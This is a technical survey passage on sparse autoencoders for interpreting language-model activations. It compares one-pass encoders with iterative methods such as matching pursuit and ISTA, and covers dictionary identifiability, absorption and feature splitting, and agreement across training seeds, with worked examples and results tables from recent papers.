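Matching pursuit is a greedy method that adds one direction at a time. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) describe each step as selecting the direction that best matches the residual, the part of the activation still unexplained. The step then subtracts the residual's projection onto that direction. The residual starts as $h$, so matching pursuit first selects $d_3$ with a weight of 1.2. That leaves (0.28, 0.28, −0.64), and the next step adds $d_1$ or $d_2$ with a weight of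 0.28. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a common variant, refits all the weights after each step, but it can't drop $d_3$ once selected.

A search over all three pairs finds the right answer. The activation has a squared length of 2, and the methods leave these squared errors:

| Method | Directions selected | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Top two dot products, used as weights | $d_3$, $d_1$ | 1.00 |
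| Matching pursuit | $d_3$, $d_1$ | 0.48 |
| Top two dot products, weights refitted | $d_3$, $d_1$ | 0.44 |
| Search over all pairs | $d_1$, $d_2$ | 0 |

The simple encoder's error is 1.00, of which 0.56 comes from wrong weights and 0.44 from choosing the wrong directions. A researcher who used only orthogonal matching pursuit as a reference would find that it has the same error as the refitted top-two code, 0.44, and wrongly conclude that no better choice of directions existed.

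Exhaustive search is infeasible at realistic dictionary sizes. The Gemma SAEs described earlier have 73,728 directions with 160 active at a time, which gives about $10^{494}$ combinations.

### Revising the whole code with ISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) avoids early commitments by adjusting all the weights at every step. For non-negative weights and the loss $F$, the update is

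$$z^{(t+1)} = \text{ReLU}\left(z^{(t)} + \alpha\left[D^\top\left(h - Dz^{(t)}\right) - \lambda/2\right]\right)$$

The current residual is $h - Dz^{(t)}$. Multiplying it by $D^\top$ measures how well each direction matches the residual, and the $\lambda/2$ term comes from the penalty and pulls each coefficient towards zero. The step size $\alpha$ must be small enough for the updates to converge, and one over the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$ is a safe choice.

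If all weights start at zero, the first step gives $\text{ReLU}(\alpha D^\top h - \alpha\lambda/2)$. This is an ordinary SAE encoder that uses the dictionary directions as its weights. From the next step on, active directions that overlap lower each other's scores. Vafaii and colleagues call this explaining away, meaning that evidence for one feature counts for less once other features account for it.

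In the example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights develop as follows:

| Step | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 0.572 | 0.572 | 0.540 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| limit | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The first step makes the same mistake as the top-two rule. By the third step, the weights on $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both larger than the weight on $d_3$, so keeping the two largest weights and refitting them gives the exact code.

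However, ISTA's limit still gives $d_3$ a small weight, because that code has a penalised loss of 0.195, slightly below the true code's 0.200. With $\lambda = 1$, the limit would be 0.29, 0.29 and 0.36, and $d_3$ would have the largest weight. So even a perfect optimiser can move away from the true features if the penalty is badly chosen, and a smaller amortisation gap doesn't guarantee a more accurate code.

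*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups ISTA with FISTA, which also repeats shrinkage steps. FISTA applies each update at a point extrapolated from the last two codes, so it approaches the same minimum in fewer steps. LISTA, an unrolled encoder, learns the weights of a few shrinkage steps from data.

### Why better encoder weights are not enough

The simple encoder in the example is weaker than a trained SAE encoder, whose weights don't have to equal the dictionary directions. For this dictionary, training could find encoder weights equal to the inverse of the dictionary matrix, which recover every non-negative code exactly. The row for $d_3$ is (0, 0, 1.89), which gives zero for both $d_1$ and $d_2$. The row for $d_1$ is (1, 0, −1.13), which subtracts the contribution of $d_3$, and the row for $d_2$ is similar.

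Now add a fourth direction, $d_4 = (0, 0, 1)$, and suppose at most two of the four directions are active at once, with positive weights. Each possible activation still has only one such code, so a search would find it. But the encoder row for $d_3$ has to be orthogonal to $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_4$, or their activity would change its output when they are active together with $d_3$. The only row orthogonal to all three is (0, 0, 0), which doesn't respond to $d_3$ either, so no choice of encoder weights works for every code.

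O'Neill and colleagues prove this in general. They assume that codes have at most $K$ non-zero weights out of $N$, with $K \geq 2$, and that any such combination can occur. The activations have $M$ dimensions, with

$$K \log(N/K) \leq M < N$$

and the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property, which means that it roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Under these conditions compressed sensing can recover the codes, up to sign. The theorem states that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity nevertheless has a non-zero amortisation gap.

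The proof is by contradiction. Let $W$ be the $N \times N$ matrix that applies the dictionary to a code and then applies the encoder's linear map. It passes through an $M$-dimensional space, so its rank is at most $M$. When only direction $i$ is active, the encoder must return the weight of $i$ and give zero or negative values for all other directions, so that the ReLU removes them. When $i$ and $j$ are active together, the values before the ReLU are the sums of those for $i$ alone and $j$ alone, so the output for $i$ is correct only if $j$ contributes exactly zero to it. This holds for every pair, so $W$ is diagonal with no zeros on its diagonal. Its rank is therefore $N$, which contradicts the bound of $M$.

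O'Neill and colleagues didn't measure the gap for TopK encoders. The argument about pairs seems to apply to the weights these encoders assign too, since a TopK encoder leaves the selected values unchanged. It might always select the right directions, but it couldn't also give all of them the right weights on every code. If the selected directions are right, least squares could correct the weights without a new search.

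The theorem does not quantify the gap, and it concerns exact recovery of every possible code. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier results in which a one-pass encoder recovers most codes with high probability if the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. An SAE could therefore be almost perfect on the activations that occur in practice. The theorem does not apply to encoders with several layers or iterations.

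Vafaii and colleagues prove a related result for noisy activations, which holds even when there are no more directions than dimensions. In their setting, each feature is either on or off, independently of the others, and the encoder has to calculate the probability that it is on. If the feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no single weighted sum of the activation's values is enough to calculate that probability exactly for every activation. The right weight for each value depends on the rest of the activation, but a one-pass encoder always uses the same weights. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK encoders with a fixed threshold, but not TopK encoders, because whether a feature is active in those also depends on the scores of all the others.

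Noise is also a problem for the inverse matrix in the three-direction case. An error of 0.1 in the activation's last coordinate changes the weight of $d_3$ by 0.19 and the other two weights by 0.11 each.

### Measuring the gap when the truth is known

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on 8-dimensional synthetic activations built from 16 directions, with three active at a time. They matched each learned feature with a true one, then averaged the correlations between true and recovered weights to get a score.

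With the true codes as training targets, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than an SAE encoder. Its advantage was slightly larger in a bigger test with 1,000 directions in 200 dimensions. In the next experiment, all methods used the true dictionary and the encoders were trained only to reconstruct the activations, which is the substitution test under ideal conditions. MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and optimising the codes for each activation, starting from the SAE's codes, scored highest.

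SAEs, SAEs with optimised codes and MLPs recovered the codes about equally well when they also had to learn the dictionary, with MLPs slightly ahead. Full sparse coding, which optimises the codes during dictionary learning as well, scored over 10% higher than the others. Optimising the codes therefore helped a great deal with the true dictionary but hardly at all with the one the SAE had learned. This agrees with the finding in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that the dictionary was the bigger bottleneck.

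Sparse coding's advantage was largest in settings where compressed sensing predicts that the true code can be recovered. We would expect this pattern from a decoder limit, since in harder settings every method may fail to recover the code. Sparse coding's advantage was smaller when a few features were much more common than the rest, as they are in language models.

### GPT-2 with a larger encoder

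O'Neill and colleagues trained three systems on real activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each system had 16,896 directions. The first was an ordinary ReLU SAE, the second had an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden units, and the third used a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which finds each code in 100 optimisation steps during which active features suppress one another. They then used GPT-4o to test the interpretability of 500 features from each system. Their F1 score combines the share of GPT-4o's positive predictions that were right with the share of activating texts it found.

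| Encoder | Normalised error | Active directions | Features never active | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder had lower error with fewer active directions, and its features were easier to describe. This counts against the worry that a more powerful encoder must produce less interpretable features. But each system learned its own dictionary, so the improvement may come from better directions as well as better codes. The LCA result is hard to interpret because LCA's codes were about half as long as the SAE's, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't tuned it properly.

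The F1 scores also have a weakness found in tests on random models, where features that respond to one token score very well. Two of the three MLP features the paper shows are each tied to a single word ("to" before an infinitive and "than" in comparisons). O'Neill and colleagues say the MLP's advantage needs further investigation.

An MLP encoder, like a powerful supervised reader, may compute properties that the language model never computed. ISTA has no weights to train, which makes it a safer reference for a frozen dictionary, but it takes more computation. By the formulas in the paper, encoding and reconstructing one GPT-2 activation takes about 52 million arithmetic operations with the SAE and 324 million with the MLP. A hundred steps of per-activation optimisation take about 5.2 billion, 100 times as many as the SAE.

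### Better reconstruction without better features

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute several known faults of SAEs to one-pass encoding: absorption, feature splitting, dead features (never active) and dense features (active on a large share of texts). They found that stronger sparsity typically made several of these faults worse. They then reduced the encoder's role, either by refining its codes for each activation or by solving for the codes without it. Several measures of the faults improved significantly, which they see as support for their explanation.

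Vafaii and colleagues review that study's detailed results and describe them as more mixed. Additional ISTA steps improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK SAEs, but probe scores hardly changed. Solving for the codes from scratch made splitting worse in a TopK SAE for Gemma and produced more dead features in a standard SAE for Pythia. On Pythia-160M, however, both kinds of optimisation made targeted probes more selective and generally improved intervention results.

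Reconstruction can improve while probes stay the same. If refinement increases every weight of the plural-subject feature by 10%, for example, it undoes some of the shrinkage from the sparsity penalty and improves the reconstruction. But the texts stay in the same order when ranked by that feature, so a probe based on it has the same AUC. A probe improves only if the feature becomes active on texts where the encoder had missed it, or inactive on texts where it didn't belong.

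Sun and colleagues also propose a compromise, LocA-SAE, which divides the features into groups and gives each group its own one-pass encoder. According to the same review, it eliminated dead features, which never activate, on Gemma but scored below the standard SAE on the probes. A dictionary without dead features can still be worse at isolating the concepts a researcher wants.

Other researchers have trained SAEs with the stronger encoder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses matching pursuit as the encoder of an SAE called MP-SAE. Chanin's *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025) compares MP-SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All the SAEs had about 32,000 directions, with either about 85 or about 265 active, and were trained on the same 300 million tokens. The MP-SAEs reconstructed best at both sparsity levels. But they all did notably worse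 than the other SAEs on probes limited to one or 16 features, and they had much more absorption.

Chanin thinks the expressive encoder is the likely cause, because absorption can reconstruct more with the same number of active directions. The earlier "elephant" example shows how this could happen. Suppose the activation is the sum of a direction for "begins with e" and a perpendicular one for the animal, and the dictionary's "elephant" feature points halfway between them. Matching pursuit selects "elephant" first and subtracts its projection, which leaves nothing, so the "begins with e" feature scores zero and stays inactive. A one-pass encoder computes its scores from the original activation, where "begins with e" still scores well, so it would have to learn weights that suppress this feature.

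MP-SAEs are also slow to train. They took around 24 hours on one H100 processor, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE, and could take over 100 hours without a limit on the number of steps. Each step needs as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder, and the steps have to run one after another. A version with exactly 85 steps for every activation trained more than three times faster than the standard MP-SAE and reconstructed slightly better. Chanin says this was not a rigorous analysis, but recommends that people who want to interpret a model try other SAEs first.

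Leask and colleagues combined matching pursuit with a dictionary that takes about 1% of an SAE's training time to build. Their method, ITDA, adds an activation to the dictionary as a new direction whenever the existing directions reconstruct it badly. When they inserted the reconstructions into Pythia models, the loss was similar to that with SAEs or slightly worse. On Gemma-2 it was substantially worse, so selecting directions for each activation doesn't compensate for a dictionary that suits the model poorly.

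### Changing the encoder and the learning rule together

Vafaii and colleagues' own method, BeFOND, has done better on the tests where MP-SAEs did badly. Instead of using an encoder, it starts with an estimate of how likely every feature is to be on for a given activation, then revises all the estimates together over ten steps, so that overlapping features compete. Ordinary training changes a feature's dictionary direction less if the feature is rarely active, and BeFOND's learning rule largely compensates for this.

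They tested it on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B with up to 524,288 directions. The table compares the largest version with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and with mean-field inference, another iterative method, whose dictionary they trained with the standard optimiser Adam. The first score is the accuracy of single-feature probes. The second is the causal editing score, where an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5.

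| Method | Codes | Training tokens | Single-feature probes | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | iterative | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Mean-field | iterative | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope | one pass | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

BeFOND's editing score is close to the 0.87 that Karvonen and colleagues reported for a supervised method, if the set-ups are comparable. Its advantage on single-feature probes is much smaller. The best one-pass SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens scored 0.774. The methods' scores were closer with five features per probe.

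Iterative codes do not explain BeFOND's success by themselves, because the mean-field method also optimises the code for each activation, yet it did worse than the one-pass SAEs on both tests. BeFOND differs from the mean-field method in both how it learns the dictionary and how it infers codes, so the comparison doesn't isolate either change. On synthetic data, Vafaii and colleagues came closer to isolating one change by switching off the competition between overlapping features. BeFOND then recovered fewer true directions, and the drop was larger when the directions overlapped more. The codes used in training therefore affect which dictionary a method learns.

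### Reading a gain and a tie

If a reference encoder does better with the same dictionary and sparsity, the original encoder was limiting that score. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports a gain of this kind in reconstruction error. The activations and directions did not change, so the part of the error that disappeared was a decoder limit. This conclusion applies only to the score that improved, so a gain in reconstruction is not evidence that the encoder was hiding a plural-subject feature. For evidence of that, the researcher needs a direction that becomes active on plural subjects with the new codes, including in sentences she didn't use to find it.

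A tie can have several causes. The reference may be weak in the same way as the encoder, as orthogonal matching pursuit was in the three-direction example. The score may be too coarse to register better codes. Or the encoder may be close to the best this dictionary allows.

Even if the substitution test shows no gain, the dictionary may still be causing the error. If we remove $d_2$ from the example, only $d_1$ and $d_3$ remain. Every method that refits its weights, including exhaustive search, then leaves a squared error of 0.44, because there is only one pair to select. The test shows no gain, but putting $d_2$ back would remove the error completely.

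Similarly, faults in a trained dictionary can go unnoticed. The SAE learned its directions together with a one-pass encoder, so training favoured directions that this encoder could use. Directions that only a stronger encoder could have separated may never have developed, and switching to a stronger encoder after training doesn't add them to the dictionary.

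## Testing the dictionary itself

If a dictionary has no plural-subject direction, no encoder can supply it. To test for this, researchers reverse the substitution test by computing every code with a strong method and changing the dictionary. Ideally, one of the dictionaries would be the true one. Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so most of this work uses synthetic activations that researchers build from directions they choose.

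### One search method, three dictionaries

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* runs the test on activations $h = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are random directions that stand for concepts. Ten concepts are active at a time, each with a weight between 0 and 1. With 100 concepts, the activations have 47 dimensions, which should be enough to recover $z$ according to compressed sensing theory.

The test data contain combinations of concepts that never occur in training. Whenever concept 1 is active in the training data, the other nine active concepts come from concepts 2 to 50. In the test data, they come from concepts 51 to 100. An encoder that detects concept 1 partly through the concepts that accompany it in training will therefore fail.

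The researchers ran FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, on three kinds of dictionary. The first came from a trained SAE. The second came from classical dictionary learning, which alternates between computing codes with FISTA and adjusting the directions to reduce the error. The third was the true dictionary, which they call the oracle. They then paired each learned feature with a true concept and averaged the correlations between recovered and true weights, so a perfect score is 1.

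| Codes from | Dictionary from | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | SAE | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| FISTA | SAE | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| FISTA | classical dictionary learning | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| FISTA | the truth (oracle) | 0.95 or more |

Replacing the dictionary removed most of the failure, while replacing the encoder barely helped. The SAE directions had the right lengths but pointed the wrong way, and rescaling them changed nothing. The oracle kept its score at every size up to 10,000 concepts, and a classifier using its codes was about 97% accurate on unseen combinations. The activations therefore had the structure that SAEs are designed to find, and the SAEs' failure was a decoder limit.

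A more powerful encoder also failed to handle new combinations. In a small version with three concepts in two dimensions, the researchers added a layer to the SAE's encoder. The SAE then recovered the training combinations almost perfectly but mapped the unseen combination onto those.

Classical dictionary learning also failed when there were 5,000 concepts. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the true ones, or an angle of about 75 degrees. The SAEs did about as badly. Even the TopK SAE, which activated the right number of features, selected the right ones only 3% of the time.

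The researchers conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem, but much of the failure at 5,000 concepts could come from a shortage of data. They used 5,000 training examples at every size. With 5,000 concepts and ten active at a time, each concept appears in only about ten examples. Classical dictionary learning also did poorly on 100 concepts when each appeared in about ten examples. It scored about 0.5 with 100 training examples and 0.98 with 1,000.

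The SAEs were also not very sparse. With 100 concepts, the ReLU and JumpReLU versions activated about 90% of their features on each example. Ninety directions in 47 dimensions can reconstruct almost any activation, whichever directions they are, so the SAEs could reconstruct activations well without learning the true ones. A stronger sparsity penalty might have produced better dictionaries.

### Why better codes help in some studies

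O'Neill and colleagues found that better codes helped a great deal, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports clear gains in reconstruction. These results are compatible with those above because the benefit of better codes depends on how good the dictionary already is.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, for example, about 90% of a TopK SAE's dictionary directions were close to true ones in an experiment with 100 concepts. FISTA, using this dictionary, scored 0.87 on unseen combinations. In another experiment of the same size, the score with the TopK encoder's own codes levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45. If the two experiments are comparable, replacing the encoder about doubled the score.

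*Beyond SAEs* shows the same pattern over a range of sizes. Its synthetic activations have 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active directions, all equally common. The researchers froze each trained dictionary and recomputed the codes with FISTA:

| SAE type | True directions | Dictionary's cosine with the truth | Encoder's codes | FISTA's codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
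| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last two columns give the correlation with the true codes. FISTA nearly closes the gap when the dictionary is accurate but doesn't narrow it when the dictionary is poor. The cosine of 0.18 in the last row is hardly better than chance, since the best match in a random dictionary of that size would have a cosine of about 0.14.

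The choice of measure also matters. In the last row, FISTA raised the share of variance explained from 0.400 to 0.423, but the codes were no closer to the truth.

The researchers also used FISTA throughout training, in a method they call Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). After each search, ConSDL refits the weights without the sparsity penalty. It also penalises pairs of directions that are very similar and active on the same example. ConSDL recovered dictionaries and codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including those with 12,288 directions, where each direction appeared in an average of about 4,900 of the million training examples. Computing codes separately for each activation can therefore work with large dictionaries, but the comparison does not show how much of the success comes from the extra data and how much from the changes to the method.

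### When only one dictionary is right

An oracle makes sense only if there is one correct dictionary, and the data do not always determine one. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first is 1 if the subject is plural and the second is 1 if the second noun is plural. "The keys to the cabinets" produces (1, 1). A dictionary containing the two axes as directions reconstructs this activation exactly, with a weight of 1 on each. So does a dictionary containing only the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt 2$, with a weight of $\sqrt 2$.

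Other sentences may distinguish the two dictionaries. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) also occur, the axes can reconstruct them but the diagonal alone cannot. If the two nouns were always both plural or both singular, every activation would lie on the same line and both dictionaries would fit perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

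A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it, apart from trivial differences such as the order of its directions. Whether the codes are unique is a separate question, because one activation can have several codes even when the dictionary is fixed. Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ active directions, produce the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most $2k$ directions that sums to zero. If the dictionary contains no such combination, every activation has at most one code with $k$ or fewer active directions.

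A dictionary with both axes and the diagonal fails this test for $k = 2$, because

$$d_1 + d_2 - \sqrt 2\, d_3 = 0$$

The dictionary passes for $k = 1$ because no two of its three directions cancel. Real activations contain noise, so combinations that almost cancel are a problem too. The restricted isometry property rules these out by requiring the dictionary to roughly preserve the lengths of sparse codes. This property is easier to satisfy when coherence is low, meaning that no two directions are very similar.

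Learning the dictionary requires more. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* cites classical results that the dictionary is identifiable if the data are sparse and diverse enough. Diverse data contain the concepts in many different combinations, which makes it possible to tell their directions apart.

### Training SAEs that agree

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) apply these ideas to SAEs. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the features. Researchers can test this on a real model without knowing its true concepts.

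They first prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can share the same dictionary and reach the same reconstruction accuracy but still activate different features on some inputs. They then give conditions under which two runs must agree. Reconstruction error must be low, no two features can always occur together, and the weights must vary enough. The dictionary must also satisfy a weaker form of the restricted isometry property, which applies only to combinations of features that occur in the data.

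This weaker property is something researchers can measure. Take the features active on either of two activations, call this set $S$, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{|S|}$ of the matrix of their pairwise cosines. If all the directions are perpendicular, every eigenvalue is 1. The average squared deviation from this is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|} (\lambda_i - 1)^2$$

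For the two axes alone, $R$ is 0. Adding the diagonal makes the eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, so $R$ is 2/3. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 gives the combination that cancels.

Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative weights so that the dictionary would not need separate directions for a concept and its opposite, then penalised large values of $R$, and finally replaced the encoder with one that takes five steps. The table gives the agreement between training runs on synthetic data and on Pythia-160M. Dictionary agreement is the average cosine between matched directions. Code agreement is the share of features active in either run's code that are active in both.

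| Version | Synthetic: dictionary | Synthetic: codes | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: codes | Pythia: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With negative weights | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

The synthetic weights were equally likely to be positive or negative, but the TopK SAE could only use positive ones. To represent both signs, it would have needed twice as many directions as it had, which partly explains its low scores on the synthetic data.

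On Pythia, the five-step encoder had the lowest error but the worst agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to optimisation, because the same architecture succeeded on synthetic data. Pythia's activations may also violate the theorem's assumptions. The guarantee becomes exact only as the error approaches zero, and an error of 0.148 on activations of length one is far from zero.

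When the researchers replaced the SAE's one-pass encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, the penalty did raise code agreement on Pythia, from 0.40 to 0.47. This suggests that the penalty improved the dictionary in a way that the one-pass encoder couldn't use.

### What the training objective rewards

Even if there is a single true dictionary, the training objective may favor a different one. Suppose the first number in an activation now stands for "dog" and the second for "labrador". Other dogs produce (1, 0) and labradors produce (1, 1), while (0, 1) never occurs because every labrador is a dog. The true dictionary is the two axes, and a labrador's weights add up to 2. If the diagonal replaces the second axis, a labrador needs only the diagonal, with a weight of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct everything exactly, so the second has the lower loss with any sparsity penalty. Its "dog"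 feature is inactive on labradors, which is called absorption. If every breed gets its own feature and no general "dog" feature remains, the result is called feature splitting.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features must satisfy whenever the dictionary and codes together are at a minimum of the standard loss. If $\theta$ is the angle between two features' directions, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of the second feature's rescaled activity on the examples where the first feature is off. The rescaling subtracts the second feature's average activity over all examples and then divides by that average, so the result is −1 whenever the second feature is off.

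The "labrador" feature is off whenever "dog" is off, so the range contains only −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate features for "dog" and "labrador" if the first is active on all dogs. For independent features that are rarely active, the range is wide and any angle is allowed.

Absorption and splitting are decoder limits that come from the SAE's training objective, so they are not evidence that a model lacks hierarchies. Optimising the same objective better would not remove them, but a different objective, such as the Matryoshka SAE's, can reduce them.

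Features can keep splitting as the dictionary grows. If feature directions have length one, their weights add up to at least the length of the reconstruction, and equal it only if all the active directions point the same way. With enough features, the solution with the lowest loss therefore gives every direction in which there are data its own feature. Dorrell shows that splitting stops once no activation has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda/2$, with $\lambda$ as in the SAE loss given earlier. So the number of features in a large SAE is a poor estimate of the number of concepts in the model.

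Composition is a related problem. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026), a single "red triangle" feature needs fewer active directions than separate "red" and "triangle" features if the two concepts often occur together.

According to Dorrell's analysis, if a variable that runs along one line is at its lowest value for less than half of the data, the optimal SAE gives it two features with opposite directions. So if a model represents grammatical number along a single line, with singular at one end, plural at the other and many values in between, we should expect a singular feature and an opposite plural feature instead of one feature for number. Other researchers had found such opposite pairs among the very active features of SAEs on Gemma 2, and the pairs disappeared when the researchers allowed negative weights.

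The conditions also give a test for whether a dictionary suits the data. Dorrell applied it to a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On the kind of web text used in training, none of about 14 million feature pairs violated the pairwise condition. English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Violations also became more common when he applied the SAE to layers further from layer 8. In English text, one feature responded to occasional French loan words. The same feature was active on much of French Wikipedia, where the activations of a feature for "as" or "like" became a subset of its activations.

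A violation means the features are not optimal for the new data. Passing does not mean the dictionary is right, because a dictionary with absorption can pass while the true hierarchy fails. The theory also assumes the encoder finds the best codes, and trained SAEs may not reach the optimum. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* trained 200 SAEs on synthetic features, some of which were active only when others were. The optimum for two such features is known to merge them, but none of the runs did. None recovered the full dictionary either, and their codes were about ten times denser than the true ones.

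### Disagreement between random seeds

Researchers don't know a real model's true features, so they can't check an SAE against them, but they can retrain the SAE with a different random seed and see whether the same features appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with about 131,000 directions, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity.

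Such percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses two rules. The looser rule counts a feature as shared if the other dictionary has a direction whose cosine similarity with the feature's own is above 0.7. The stricter rule also requires the encoder rows to be that similar, and matching features by encoder row must give the same pairs as matching them by dictionary direction. Two SAEs might therefore agree on most directions but share few features under the stricter rule.

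Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 directions on layer 7 of GPT-2. By the looser rule, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, but many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones.

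The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they occupied similar parts of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accurately described the unstable features of another. A classifier that identified unstable features in one SAE worked almost as well on the others. They interpret the unstable features as different choices of axes within a shared subspace. For example, if activations are spread evenly over a plane, any pair of perpendicular axes describes them equally well, and the seed determines which pair the SAE learns.

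However, these subspaces have an effective dimension of around 60% of the full space, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. The overlap is therefore meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds 60%. Where it does, training with a different seed recovers a similar subspace but not necessarily the same directions within it, so labels for individual directions are partly arbitrary. This would be a representational limit for methods that assign one direction to each concept.

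If only one dictionary is correct, two runs that disagree can't both have found it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because runs can share the same error. For example, every seed may produce a "dog" feature that is inactive on labradors, because the objective rewards it. In the synthetic tests of *Beyond SAEs*, agreement between runs did correlate strongly with accuracy, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. On real vision and language models, ConSDL improved dictionary agreement by 17.6% and code agreement by 35.9% over the average of six SAE methods. The true concepts in those models aren't known, so the researchers couldn't check whether ConSDL was also more accurate.

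Martin-Linares and Ling looked for features that stay useful through repeated training. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B seven times, each time keeping the features that contributed most to next-token prediction. Of about 65,000 features, 197 were selected after both of the last two rounds. Each round copied and froze the encoder rows of the features selected before it, so the overlap is not independent evidence that the same features would appear if the SAE were trained from scratch.

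### From synthetic data to language models

Synthetic tests can prove that a method is able to miss structure that is there. Whether it misses structure in GPT-2 depends on how much GPT-2's features resemble the synthetic ones. Most of the tests in this section assume that the true directions are random, concepts occur independently, and each activation is an exact sparse sum. They also usually give the SAE a dictionary of the right size, but nobody knows the right size for a language model.

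Small changes in these assumptions can reverse the result. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the TopK SAE recovered nearly all the directions when they were equally common and fewer than half when they were not. *Beyond SAEs* found that recovery fell sharply as dictionaries grew and frequencies became more uneven, but says it is unclear which setting best reflects real activations. Related concepts may also have similar directions. When Nelson and colleagues drew the true directions from clusters, dictionary agreement for the SAE with negative weights fell from 0.94 to 0.80.

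Real features could also be easier to find than the synthetic ones. A model may have fewer concepts than the largest tests assume, or its important ones may be well separated. If its activations do not fit a sparse linear dictionary at all, the oracle's success on synthetic data is irrelevant to them.

On real activations, the comparison needs a different measure of success. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* used eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers were right 95.8% of the time with codes from classical dictionary learning, 94.6% with a TopK SAE's codes and 95.6% with the raw activations. The classical method beat the SAE on all eight tasks, so its dictionary and codes kept more of the information useful for these tasks. Its lead over raw activations is small, and a classifier can combine many features, so the result doesn't show that any one direction matches a concept.

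These tasks also don't test new combinations of concepts, and the researchers know of no public benchmark that does. To test this for grammatical number, one could remove every phrase like "the key to the cabinets" from the SAE's training text while keeping singular subjects and plural second nouns in other combinations. If the plural-subject feature then activates on the removed phrases, it probably tracks whether either noun is plural.

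## What is in the part that sparse autoencoders leave out

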